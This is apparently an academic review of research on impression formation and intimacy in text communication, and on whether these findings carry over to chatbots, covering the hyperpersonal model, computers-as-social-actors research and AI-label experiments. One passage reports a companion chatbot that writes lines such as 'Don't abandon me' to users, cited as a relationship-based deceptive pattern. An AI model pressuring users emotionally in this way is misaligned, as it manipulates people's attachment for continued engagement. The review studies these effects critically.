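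The result contradicts the older view that people form hardly any impression through a lean channel, but it supports only part of the hyperpersonal model, because an intense impression can be unfavourable. A strong impression is also not necessarily wrong. Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008) found that people judged their partners about as accurately in text chat as in person. They also found that partners settled into dominant and subordinate roles in both settings, and more distinctly in text, so the missing cues had not made people more equal.

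People also work harder to learn about each other when they communicate by text. In 2002 Tidwell and Walther had 158 strangers get acquainted either in person or by text. Personal questions and self-disclosure made up a larger share of the text conversations, and the disclosures were more intimate. This fits social information processing theory, since someone who can't see a partner's age or mood has to ask. Walther thinks the greater intimacy also suggests some strategy, because neutral questions would have filled the gaps. The greater disclosure does not by itself show that people become closer by text than in person.

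The finding is about the share of remarks that are personal, not the total number. The same study found that a conversation takes several times as long in text as in person. Suppose that in half an hour two people who meet make 100 remarks, 20 of them personal, while two people who chat by text make 40 remarks, 12 of them personal. Personal remarks make up 30 per cent of the text conversation and 20 per cent of the one in person, but the people who met have still disclosed more in total.

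Experimenters disagree about how to compare text with speech. In 2005, Epley and Kruger led interviewers to expect a partner of high or low intelligence. Some interviewed the partner over a voice link. Others thought they were interviewing the partner by text, but a researcher was sending them transcripts of answers that someone else had given aloud. The false expectations persisted after the text interviews but faded after the voice ones. Using the same words in both conditions isolated the effect of hearing a voice.

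Epley and Kruger's study also left out a difference central to social information processing theory. People who know they are writing choose different words from people who are speaking, and the transcripts contained only speech. Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010), in *Computer-Mediated Communication Versus Vocal Communication and the Attenuation of Pre-Interaction Impressions*, therefore repeated the study with real interviewees in both conditions. This time interviewers rated their text partners as more intelligent than their voice partners, and impressions changed with the number of remarks exchanged. Epley and Kruger's result probably holds for text written without a reader in mind, but it is weak evidence about ordinary correspondence.

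The repeat study supports the hyperpersonal model only loosely. The feedback part of the model was about partners living up to expectations, but Walther interprets the ratings as behavioural disconfirmation, in which people who expect an unpleasant partner make a special effort and so bring out better behaviour. That would also explain why the men made so much effort with the high school student. Because the model can accommodate both confirmation and disconfirmation, researchers need to specify in advance when each will occur. Later experiments have begun to do this by examining whether people think their partner's behaviour can be changed.

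### Strangers, friends and meeting in person

As Sherman (2013) points out, most evidence for a hyperpersonal effect, in which text increases intimacy and liking, comes from experiments with people meeting for the first time. Friends already know each other's faces and faults, so they have less to guess about each other and less room to present themselves selectively. When Sherman and her colleagues had pairs of friends talk in four ways, the friends felt closest in person, then over video, then by voice, and least close in text.

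Even among strangers the results are mixed. Scott and Fullwood review several experiments in which people who got acquainted in person enjoyed the conversation more and liked their partner more than people who used text. A 2012 literature review found that disclosures in text went deeper but didn't cover more topics. Of two later meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, one found no difference in disclosure between online and face-to-face communication, and the other found more disclosure in person, especially deeper disclosure. The second calls for some caution as a test of the model, because many of the relationships it covered already existed and the people in them communicated through several media. But it suggests that the pattern Tidwell and Walther found is not a general feature of text.

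Reviewers disagree about what a 2007 experiment by Antheunis, Valkenburg and Peter found. It compared text-only chat with chat that included video and with meeting in person. Walther reports that liking did not differ significantly between the three and that seeing the partner increased disclosure. Scott and Fullwood report that people disclosed more and asked more questions in text alone, and that this made them like each other more. The claims about liking could both be true if disclosure raised liking while something else about text lowered it by as much. The claims about disclosure conflict unless one refers to the number of disclosures and the other to their share of the conversation.

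Some of the conflict probably comes from the length of the experiments. Susan Sprecher had pairs of strangers talk twice, first by text, voice, video or in person, and then all by video. After the first conversation, the text pairs liked each other less than the other pairs, but after the second they liked each other about as much. This is roughly what social information processing theory predicts, but the second conversation gave the text pairs faces and voices as well as more time, and either change could have closed the gap.

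It is less clear whether an inflated impression lasts once the partners see each other. A 2019 experiment by Antheunis, Schouten and Walther found that people who had first met in text were more attracted to their partner in person than people who had first met by video, so the favourable impression lasted through at least one meeting. Seeing a partner may be more disappointing after a long acquaintance through text. In 2001 Walther, Slovacek and Tidwell showed some online groups photographs of their members. The photographs increased affection among new partners but reduced it in groups that had worked together for a long time without seeing each other. A photograph gives new partners information they lack, but long-term partners have already imagined each other, and the real face may compare badly with the one they imagined.

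Online dating adds a further risk because the profile itself may be false. Studies that checked profiles against the facts found that most daters misstated their age, height or weight, usually deliberately. Walther describes in his talk *Presentation and Perception on Online Dating Sites* how idealisation can help people choose a partner but also have unforeseen consequences when they meet.

Contradictory information can undo idealisation even if the two people never meet. According to Scott and Fullwood, people who chat with someone and then see a conflicting social media page like that person less and feel less sure about them. Readers give more weight to information about a person that the person can't easily control. In one experiment with invented Facebook profiles, friends' comments about the owner's looks influenced observers more than the owner's own. Poor writing can also prevent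 idealisation. Abbreviated "textspeak" makes writers seem less intelligent and less conscientious, and spelling errors make people on dating sites less attractive.

### Walther's later assessments

In 2012 Walther wrote that researchers had paid too little attention to whether the four parts of his hyperpersonal model work together, as the example of Nadia and Piet assumes they do. The blog experiment with feedback linked two parts, self-presentation and feedback, but most studies examine one at a time. Researchers had also found plenty of socialising in fast live games, even during sword fights, which challenged his claim that the channel's delays make people more sociable because nobody is pressed for time.

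He also raised a problem with the newer research, which increasingly compares one kind of online communication with another and leaves out face-to-face conversation. Such studies can show that people grow close in text, but they can't test the model's prediction that people grow closer in text than they would have in person.

By 2020 many online exchanges included photographs and video. Scott and Fullwood concluded that the model still held in many situations but worked best in its original setting, where two people exchange text and know little else about each other. Walther and Whitty (2020), in *Language, Psychology, and New New Media*, reviewed the model after 25 years and took a broader view, extending its principles to social media with pictures and video. They also listed settings that still meet its original conditions, including romance scams, in which the criminal controls what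 the victim sees and uses the victim's affectionate replies to help write the next message.

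## Whether findings about people carry over to machines

Theories about how people judge each other in text apply to chatbots only if readers treat a program's words much as they treat a person's. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. Readers judge a partner they know only through text by the partner's wording.
2. Chatbots' replies contain the same kinds of wording.
3. Readers apply the same social rules to a program as to a person.
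4. Warm wording should therefore have similar effects whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

There is good evidence that readers judge by wording. In the live chats that Walther, Loh and Granka studied, people recognised a partner's friendliness from words alone. Chatbots clearly use friendly wording too. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues quote a ChatGPT reply that begins "God, I wish I could reach through this screen" and then offers a hug. No experience lies behind the sentence, but it reads like something a friend might have written.

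It is much less certain that readers apply the same social rules. Hiniker and colleagues interviewed one person whose companion chatbot often wrote lines such as "Don't abandon me". The interviewee sometimes comforted it and sometimes pressed "regenerate" to get a different reply, then felt bad for having ignored what it had written. This person felt the kind of guilt that comes from ignoring a friend, but only after replacing the reply, which is possible only with a machine.

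### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues ran a series of experiments under the name "computers are social actors", or CASA. The best known, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to a computer. According to *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), a computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, set them a 12-question test and marked their answers, praising its own teaching as it went. The students then evaluated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

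People usually give a kinder answer when the person asking is also the person they are judging. The students did the same with the computer that had taught them. On an index of favourability, their ratings of it averaged 5.6 among those who answered on that computer and 4.5 among those who answered on another, with only ten students in each group.

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews this experiment and many others. People applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them and responded to a computer's "personality". They even thought a "specialist" television set showed better content than a "generalist" one.

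Nass and Moon explain these responses as mindless habit. A few familiar cues, such as a question or a compliment, trigger a routine that people have practised all their lives, and they follow it without considering whether it suits a machine. People can do this without sincerely believing that the computer has human qualities, so Nass and Moon reject that belief, called anthropomorphism, as the explanation.

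Reeves and Nass (1996) make the stronger claim, in *The Media Equation*, that everyone responds socially to media and that "thinking will not make it go away". They argue that the brain has not evolved a separate response to machines because, for most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially. If they are right, warm wording should affect even readers who know that a program wrote it, and years of experience should not weaken the effect.

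### A failed replication and the idea of separate scripts

In 2022 Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, mostly young women, at a Dutch university. Evaluations averaged 5.7 whether participants gave them on the same computer or on the other one. Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The original result corresponds to a d of about 1.5, which is very large for a study of manners, while the d in the replication was −0.03. With 132 people, the replication could have missed an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but not one close to the original.

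Heyselaar suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data and so were polite to both. The scores fit this explanation, since both groups averaged close to the 5.6 that the original students gave when they rated the computer on that same computer. They also fit a simpler explanation, that Dutch students in 2022 rated more generously than Stanford students three decades earlier.

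Heyselaar favors novelty as the explanation. The original students used computers daily, but mostly for email and word processing, and a machine that commented on their performance was new to them. Later studies found social responses to a car navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This pattern only weakly supports the explanation, because a chatbot in 2003 was hardly more familiar than a talking navigation system in 2005. A study that followed the same people through three weeks of conversations with a chatbot is more persuasive. Their ratings of the chatbot's likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation.

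*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) defends CASA for today's chatbots by arguing that they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. The novelty argument gets weaker every year, at least for people who use a chatbot daily. The argument about cues is stronger. The computer in the politeness experiment called itself "this computer" and never mentioned a feeling, so the replication tested politeness towards a machine that used almost no warm wording. The replication refutes the claim that everyone responds socially to any computer, but it does not show how people respond to a program that writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting."

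Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) proposed a different revision. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) explains it, people who spend a lot of time with machines gradually build scripts for dealing with them, which replace the scripts they had carried over from dealing with people. A script is a learned routine for a type of encounter, such as greeting, ordering and paying in a café. A user who would never ask a friend the same question six times, or leave without saying goodbye, may do both with a chatbot without feeling rude.

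On this view, people still respond socially to machines, but by partly different rules from those they use with other people. Findings about people would then carry over only where the two sets of rules agree, so researchers would have to check each effect separately. The proposal is hard to refute unless someone specifies the rules for machines in advance, but it does imply that experienced users should respond differently from beginners.

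### The same words under two labels

A source label is what a participant is told about who wrote a message. Experiments that change only the label and keep the words the same measure how much believing that a person wrote the message adds to its effect. If readers applied exactly the same rules to programs and people, the label would make no difference.

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by a person or a language model. The researchers varied both the real author and the author named on the label. Participants felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*,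 found that people felt equally heard by either author when the labels were truthful.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read an AI-written reply that was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found it more empathic under the human label. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a different model and 272 people, who rated the reply's empathy at 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label.

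In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) similarly found that readers rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labelled as coming from an AI. They rated it no higher when the label credited a human and an AI together. Kleinert and colleagues found that the label also affects how close people feel to a conversation partner.

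The main exception is *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), in which participants judged advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first experiment, labelling the advice as human or AI had no clear effect, but 288 of 931 participants were excluded because they could not correctly recall their instructions. The second experiment repeated the label on every page, with a picture of a person or a robot, and small effects appeared.

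| Experiment | What people rated | Advantage of the human label (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to them | 0.34 |
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to them | 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Quality and empathy of advice to someone else | No clear difference |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality of advice to someone else | 0.26 |
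| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Emotional empathy of that advice | 0.21 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.34 means that the average rating under the human label exceeds about 63 per cent of ratings under the AI label. These differences are modest, but they may be larger for people who receive the advice themselves, because someone grading advice meant for another person has less reason to care whether anyone felt concern when giving it.

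A label effect does not by itself refute the argument for transfer. Suppose warm wording raises a rating from 4 to 5 under a human label and from 3.5 to 4.5 under an AI label. The AI label lowers the rating by half a point, but warm wording adds one point under either label. Transfer would fail only if that gain largely disappeared under the AI label.

Festor and colleagues' first experiment provides a rough check on whether findings about people carry over to machines. GPT-4's advice beat the human-written advice on overall quality by 0.49 points on a five-point scale when the advice was labelled as human, and by 0.39 points when it was labelled as AI. For cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), the gaps were 0.60 and 0.44. About three quarters of the advantage remained under the AI label, and the drop was small enough that it could be chance. But the two sets of texts differed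 in more than warmth. The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues changed the style more directly. People who knew they were using a chatbot still rated its warm version more than a point warmer, but the experiment had no human label for comparison.

Some kinds of warmth probably carry over better than others. Rubin and colleagues found that the AI label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring. In Zhao's replication, the label clearly lowered ratings of sharing feelings and of caring, but the difference for cognitive empathy was smaller and could have been due to chance. An AI label should therefore weaken "I can see why that hurt" less than "I feel your pain", because recognising a feeling doesn't require having one.

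People can also feel less judged and less anxious when they believe a supportive message comes from an AI. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 600 people imagine arriving late for work and listen to a rude supervisor. After writing about it, the participants all heard the same recorded message of support, attributed to either a coworker or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and felt less anxious. A second study with 1,099 people found the same when the human was a stranger on a helpline. These results fit the idea of separate scripts better than the idea that people treat a program simply as a less convincing person, in which case the AI should have helped them less on every measure.

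Outside the laboratory, chatbot users normally know they are talking to a machine. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, labelled replies truthfully and let people choose whether each came from a human or an AI. In four studies people chose a human 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic. The gap in ratings was about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 when the human replies had been selected for quality. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from comparing it with unremarkable human replies.

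Labels have less consistent effects on persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), by contrast, debating with a chatbot reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory by 5.88 points more when they thought the chatbot was human. People in a live debate may judge their opponent as well as the argument, in which case labels should matter more for chatbots than for leaflets.

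### The hyperpersonal model with a program as partner

The hyperpersonal model depends more on the partner being human than the other theories do, because each of its four parts assumes two people. Only some of those parts have a close counterpart in a chatbot.

Human senders choose what to reveal. When Piet deleted "search the archive" and wrote Nadia a patient answer, he was hiding his irritation. A chatbot has no irritation to hide and no private self, but its answers look similar and are more consistent than Piet could manage. The user still chooses what to reveal, though a user who worries less about being judged may also edit less.

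People fill gaps in what they know about another person with flattering guesses, but they probably don't do the same with a chatbot. In a pilot study by Raveendhran and Foulk, 199 American adults rated their expectation that humans are capable of empathy at 6.41 out of 7, and their expectation for AI at 2.69. People who expect so little are unlikely to imagine that a friendly sentence comes from a devoted friend. They may be pleasantly surprised instead. In later studies, Raveendhran and Foulk found that support from an AI exceeded people's expectations of its empathy. Companion apps offer another route to an ideal partner. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that users can set a companion's appearance, gender and personality. A user who wants a patient companion can ask for one instead of having to guess, as Nadia did with Piet.

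The channel matches best. Users can compose and edit as freely as in any other written exchange, and the chatbot's quick replies at any hour remove the waiting that slows friendships by letter or email. But no later photograph or meeting can correct an inflated impression of a chatbot. Any correction has to come from elsewhere, for example when an update changes its manner or it loses track of what the user told it.

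Similar feedback occurs with chatbots, since affectionate messages from the user make affectionate replies more likely. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots and describe a self-referential loop, in which users help to create the authenticity they perceive. Piet, however, took more care because he wanted to live up to Nadia's opinion of him, and he might in time have tired of her questions. A chatbot has no such wish and doesn't tire. Because there is no second person whose own needs would limit the exchange, it can intensify unless developers build in a limit.

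### Five predictions

If warm wording also affects people when it comes from a chatbot, even less strongly, several results should follow, including more disclosure by users and a liking for the chatbot's praise. The prediction about disclosure rests on an account of intimacy, summarised by Hiniker and colleagues, in which one person reveals something vulnerable and the other responds with acceptance. *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human* (2021) called it unclear whether such techniques work with computer agents, although CASA suggests that they do. The prediction about praise also comes from CASA. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* (2017) lists a preference for computers that flatter their users among CASA's findings. If people respond to compliments out of habit, they should do so whether or not anyone has judged their work.

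| Prediction | Source theory | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording alone changes perceived warmth | Social information processing theory | Readers who know a chatbot wrote the replies find warm and neutral versions equally warm |
| Disclosure raises intimacy | Two-step account of intimacy, extended to machines by CASA | Users feel no closer after personal disclosures than after small talk |
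| Bonds grow with repeated exchange | Social information processing theory | Closeness stays level or falls over weeks of use |
| Warmth raises trust and so reliance | Research on warmth and competence | Users accept a chatbot's answers equally often in warm and neutral wording |
| Unearned praise still pleases | CASA, with its account of mindless habit | Users who know that praise is automatic enjoy it no more than a reply without praise |

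## Perceived intimacy

The prediction that disclosure will bring users closer to a chatbot comes from a model of intimacy that the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988. As Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Not such fast friends?*, one person reveals a personal feeling, value or belief, which gives the partner a chance to show understanding, validation and care. If the first person perceives the response that way, they feel closer to the partner. Closeness then builds as the two take turns.

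Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm dreading my brother's wedding. We haven't spoken in two years." The reply "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard!" is warm, but it would fit almost any complaint. The user would probably feel better understood by "Two years is a long silence to break in front of all those guests", which contains no praise or emoji but responds to what they wrote. If the model is right, warm wording should increase intimacy mainly when users read it as a response to what they disclosed.

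The model depends on what the discloser perceives, so it doesn't strictly require a partner who understands anything. A chatbot's reply can come across as understanding, but a user who believes that a program can't care may appreciate the reply without feeling closer to the chatbot.

### Liking, parasocial interaction and attachment

Perceived intimacy often accompanies liking, but people can have one without the other. A patient may feel that a brusque doctor understands them, and someone may enjoy a colleague's jokes for years without feeling known. When Leckfor and colleagues had strangers either discuss personal topics or make small talk, the personal topics made them feel closer but did not clearly increase their wish to meet again.

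Intimacy in Reis and Shaver's sense also differs from the bonds that audiences form with media figures. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television audiences come to feel that they know a presenter who chats to them as if to a friend. They called this parasocial interaction, and it is one-sided because the presenter can't hear the viewer. But a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, so a user can disclose something and get a response to it. Chatbots still resemble presenters in that they show millions of people the same friendly manner, and they have no life of their own to share.

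Perceived intimacy can be studied in a single conversation. Attachment takes longer to form, so experiments on it need to run for weeks, as one four-week trial of relationship-seeking models did.

### The overlapping-circles scale

The Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, published by Arthur Aron and his colleagues in 1992, is a widely used measure of closeness. It is a series of pictures of two circles, one for the participant and one for the partner, which overlap more in each successive picture. Participants choose the picture that best describes the relationship, and its position in the series is their score.

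Leckfor and colleagues used seven pictures of circles. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used nine in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They cite a correlation of 0.86 between people's scores two weeks apart, which is high for a single question. In their own data, scores on the circles correlated at 0.72 with scores on a longer questionnaire about closeness.

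The circles take a few seconds to complete, and participants don't have to agree on what "intimate" means. But they don't measure whether participants feel understood, which is the other half of perceived intimacy. Leckfor and colleagues measured closeness by averaging the circles score with answers to two questions that compared the relationship with other relationships. They also asked how much participants felt understood, validated and cared for. Those answers correlated with closeness at only 0.51.

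### Why a disclosure may count for more in text

*The Disclosure-Intimacy Link in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2011) extended the hyperpersonal model with a theory about how people explain why someone discloses something personal. If a student tells a stranger in person that she failed her first exams, the stranger may notice that she is nervous, or that she talks this way to everyone, and attribute the confession to that. In text those explanations are harder to see, so the stranger is more likely to attribute it to something between the two of them, such as trust, and to feel closer to her as a result.

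To test this, the researchers asked 85 students to agree on survival tips for new students with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The pairs talked in person or by instant messenger. The partner always gave the same tips, but backed up two of them with either intimate or impersonal material. Students in the text chats were more likely to attribute the partner's disclosures to the relationship, and this was associated with greater intimacy. *From Perception to Behavior* (Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, 2013), a second report on the same experiment, adds that these students also judged the disclosures more intimate and answered with more intimate ones of their own. After exclusions, only 79 students remained, about 20 in each version of the conversation.

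Later work supports part of this account. *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication* (2017) found that how people explained a disclosure partly accounted for how much they liked the person who made it. But these explanations did not lead people to disclose anything in return, so they probably can't account for the whole exchange Reis and Shaver described.

The theory also gives a reason to expect a chatbot's disclosures to create less intimacy, because it is hard for a reader to believe that a program confided in them out of trust when it would write the same sentence to anyone. The extra effect of disclosure in text may therefore depend on believing that a person wrote it.

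### Strangers who talk by text

Disclosures may count for more in text, but Leckfor and colleagues expected intimate questions to work less well there, because text lacks the nods and tones of voice that show a listener's interest. They assigned 286 pairs of unacquainted students to 36 minutes of conversation, in person or by text message, using either small talk or the "Fast Friends" questions. These 36 questions, which Aron and others devised in 1997 to bring strangers closer, become more personal as the conversation goes on.

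| Conversation | Depth of own disclosure (1 to 9) | Partner's responsiveness (1 to 5) | Closeness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, intimate | 6.81 | 4.16 | 3.25 |
| In person, small talk | 5.04 | 3.86 | 2.74 |
| Text, intimate | 5.43 | 3.87 | 2.89 |
| Text, small talk | 4.28 | 3.61 | 2.48 |

Intimate questions raised closeness by 0.51 points in person and 0.41 by text, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But people who texted felt less close than those who spoke in person, whatever they talked about. Strangers who had an intimate conversation by text felt only about as close as strangers who made small talk in person.

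Leckfor and colleagues attribute the gap to disclosure. People who texted disclosed less, people who disclosed less found their partner less responsive, and those who found their partner less responsive felt less close. Once the analysis controlled for disclosure, texting had no detectable further effect on how responsive a partner seemed. This sequence fits Reis and Shaver's model, but the study did not randomise how much people disclosed, so people may have disclosed more because they already felt close.

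Social information processing theory predicts that text will produce less closeness than speech in conversations of equal length, but extra time does not reliably close the gap. Leckfor and colleagues cite experiments in which people using instant messages had 20 to 67 per cent longer and still felt less close. However, *An Experimental Test of Processes Underlying Self-Disclosure in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2009) reports that pairs of men and women who were given twice as long in text-only chat disclosed more than pairs who talked in person. According to Jiang and colleagues, the only proposed explanation that held up in that experiment was that people asked each other more direct questions in text. A chatbot that keeps asking questions might encourage disclosure in the same way.

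Jiang and colleagues also doubt some of the best-known evidence for intimate disclosure in text, Tidwell and Walther's 2002 experiment. The most private kind of disclosure was rare in person and absent in text. The coding scheme also ranked any expression of emotion as more intimate than any fact, so "I love autumn" would count as more intimate than "I have been in prison".

The 2011 theory and the texting experiment can be reconciled because they concern different quantities. Jiang and colleagues held the partner's disclosures constant and measured how much intimacy they produced. Leckfor and colleagues let people disclose as much as they liked, and people disclosed less in text than in person. For each point of extra disclosure, intimate questions raised closeness by 0.36 points in text and 0.29 in person. Jiang and colleagues would predict a difference in that direction, though one of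 this size means little on its own. Text may slightly increase the effect of each disclosure while reducing how much people disclose. A chatbot can produce a long, personal reply in seconds, so its side of the conversation wouldn't be short of disclosures.

### Fast Friends with a language model

Kleinert and colleagues tested the effect of having a language model supply one side of the exchange. In two studies, 492 students at German universities spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner of the same gender. All answered three introductory questions about their name, home and studies. Some then answered eight small-talk questions, while others answered eight "deep talk" questions on topics such as their most treasured memory or what they value in a friendship. After each answer, they read their partner's answer to the same question.

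The researchers had collected all the answers beforehand, so there was no live partner. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory, believing another person in the room would read them. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google model, which the researchers asked in February 2024 to invent six typical students aged 25 and answer from their perspective. The one-sentence instruction didn't mention warmth or openness. Random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds helped make the exchange seem live.

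In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would feel closer to the human partners, especially in deep talk. Instead, closeness after deep talk averaged 4.48 out of 9 for the AI's answers and 3.85 for the human ones. After small talk, the human answers scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

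The lead in deep talk looks less impressive when compared with the closeness ratings that participants gave after the introductory questions, before any deep talk or small talk. Kleinert and colleagues report how much closeness rose after that point, so the starting ratings equal the final scores minus the rise.

| Partner's answers | Start | Rise | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, deep talk | 3.15 | 1.33 | 4.48 |
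| Human, deep talk | 2.78 | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| AI, small talk | 2.83 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Human, small talk | 3.20 | 1.13 | 4.33 |

More than half of the final 0.63-point gap in deep talk was already there at the first rating. Participants had not yet read any answers to the deep questions, and the introductory answers came from the AI's characters in every group, so the most likely cause is chance in how participants were assigned. Kleinert and colleagues had preregistered a comparison of final scores, and they argue that the first rating already reflects impressions of the partner. That is a good reason to compare final scores when the groups have different expectations, but here both groups had read the same introductions and believed the same thing about their partner.

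The similarity between the two increases is a more robust result. Averaged over both kinds of conversation, closeness grew by 1.16 points with the AI's answers and 1.10 with the human ones, and a formal test ruled out more than a small difference. People who think they are writing to a person can evidently come to feel as close to an invented student as to a real one, at least within 15 minutes.

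The prediction about disclosure has less support. Deep talk produced no more closeness than small talk overall (4.17 against 4.06), whereas intimate questions clearly increased closeness in the texting experiment. One difference is that Leckfor and colleagues' pairs could respond to each other. A participant in the German study may have described a grandmother's last summer and then read about the partner's trip to Spain, with no sign that the partner had read the first story. That would matter less in an exchange about favourite films. The lack of response might explain why deep talk added little closeness when the answers came from humans, but not why it added more when they came from an AI.

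### The effect of an AI label

The second study used only deep talk and varied whether the partner was labeled human or AI. It combined the deep-talk groups from the first study with 170 new participants, who thought their partner was an AI. The answers were the same under both labels. Closeness ended at 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the gaps in the label studies of empathy.

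Closeness grew despite the label, rising by 1.03 points among people who thought they were dealing with an AI and by 1.21 among the others. More than half of the final gap was again there at the start, but this time the label plausibly explains it, since people had already learned what their partner supposedly was. Low expectations seem to have mattered more than anything that happened during the exchange.

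The paper's full title adds that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". When answers were labelled as AI, closeness averaged about 3.7 whether a person or the model had written them. But the direct test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant, so the data don't support the word "only".

Participants also wrote less to a supposed AI than to a supposed human, about 182 words in total compared with 198. Kleinert and colleagues interpret this as a sign of lower motivation. People who wrote more did feel closer to their partner, but the cause could run either way, because someone who feels close has more reason to write at length.

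### What prewritten answers can test

Prewritten answers give everyone with the same partner the same text, so a charming participant can't draw out a better reply, and researchers can change the label without changing the words. But the answers never respond to the participant, so the experiment tests the effect of reading someone's disclosures without testing responsiveness, the second step in Reis and Shaver's model. In that respect, the experiment is closer to watching Horton and Wohl's television presenter than to having a conversation, although participants thought they were having one. Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment, in which AI-written replies to people's own problems made them feel more heard, is better evidence about responsiveness.

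Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to its openness. They counted words about the self, emotions and social life, and the AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 against 32.3 for the human ones. Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores, but the correlation was only 0.24 and rests on twelve sets of answers, six from each source, so any other difference between the model's writing and the students' could have produced it. A word count is also a crude measure of disclosure, since "My friends and I love happy songs" would score very high and "The cancer came back" would score zero.

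Participants' own disclosure, measured the same way, was not significantly associated with how close they felt. In Reis and Shaver's model, the person who discloses and gets a good response should feel closer. The German result better fits the simpler idea that people warm to someone who confides in them.

The AI's personal disclosures, such as a treasured memory, were also fiction, written as if by a student. Readers who believed the student was real were reacting to a false account of a life. The same answers may have seemed odd to readers who were told an AI wrote them, because a program has no home town or degree course. An AI that wrote truthfully about itself would have much less to disclose, and the experiment can't show how close people would feel to it.

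The human partners were also limited. Six students wrote short, spontaneous answers and couldn't follow up on anything, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who are trying to make a friend. The study had no face-to-face group, so the results can't show whether text brought people closer than meeting would have. It also lacked a usable measure of behaviour. Participants played a trust game for real money, but nearly half handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

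### Deeper disclosure in live conversation

In *Can LLMs and humans be friends?* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 29 young adults in South Korea discussed 33 of the Fast Friends questions with GPT-4o, believing it was a person in another room. After each set of 11 questions, they rated how close the relationship felt compared with their other relationships, on a seven-point scale. Average closeness rose from 2.27 after the first set to 2.68 after the second and 3.52 after the third, which was the most personal.

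In a second study with 53 people, closeness again rose from set to set. A separate score for liking the partner and wanting to work with them didn't clearly change, which is further evidence that closeness and liking are different. Some participants knew from the start that their partner was an AI. This made no detectable difference to closeness, but the sample was far too small to detect an effect of the AI label of the size that Kleinert and colleagues found.

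Hong and colleagues conclude that gradually deepening disclosure increases intimacy. Their design can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of time, because no group kept talking at the same depth throughout. In the German study, closeness rose by about a point during small talk alone, so some of the increase would probably have happened without deeper disclosure.

They also set out to study reciprocity, meaning disclosure by both sides, but they varied the similarity between the participant and the chatbot's persona, and both sides disclosed in every group. Earlier experiments that Hong and colleagues review provide better evidence on reciprocity. In one, users made deeper disclosures to a chatbot that disclosed an emotion. Similarly, Kleinert and colleagues found that participants tended slightly to use more disclosing words when their partner's answers contained more of them.

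The interviews are more informative than the scores about responsiveness. Several people in the first study found the chatbot's empathy mechanical. One said, "It was disappointing that my partner only validated my responses," and would have preferred some disagreement. A good response should convey validation, among other things, but a partner who validates everything gives no sign of having understood anything in particular. In the wedding example, the reply "that sounds really hard!" has the same weakness.

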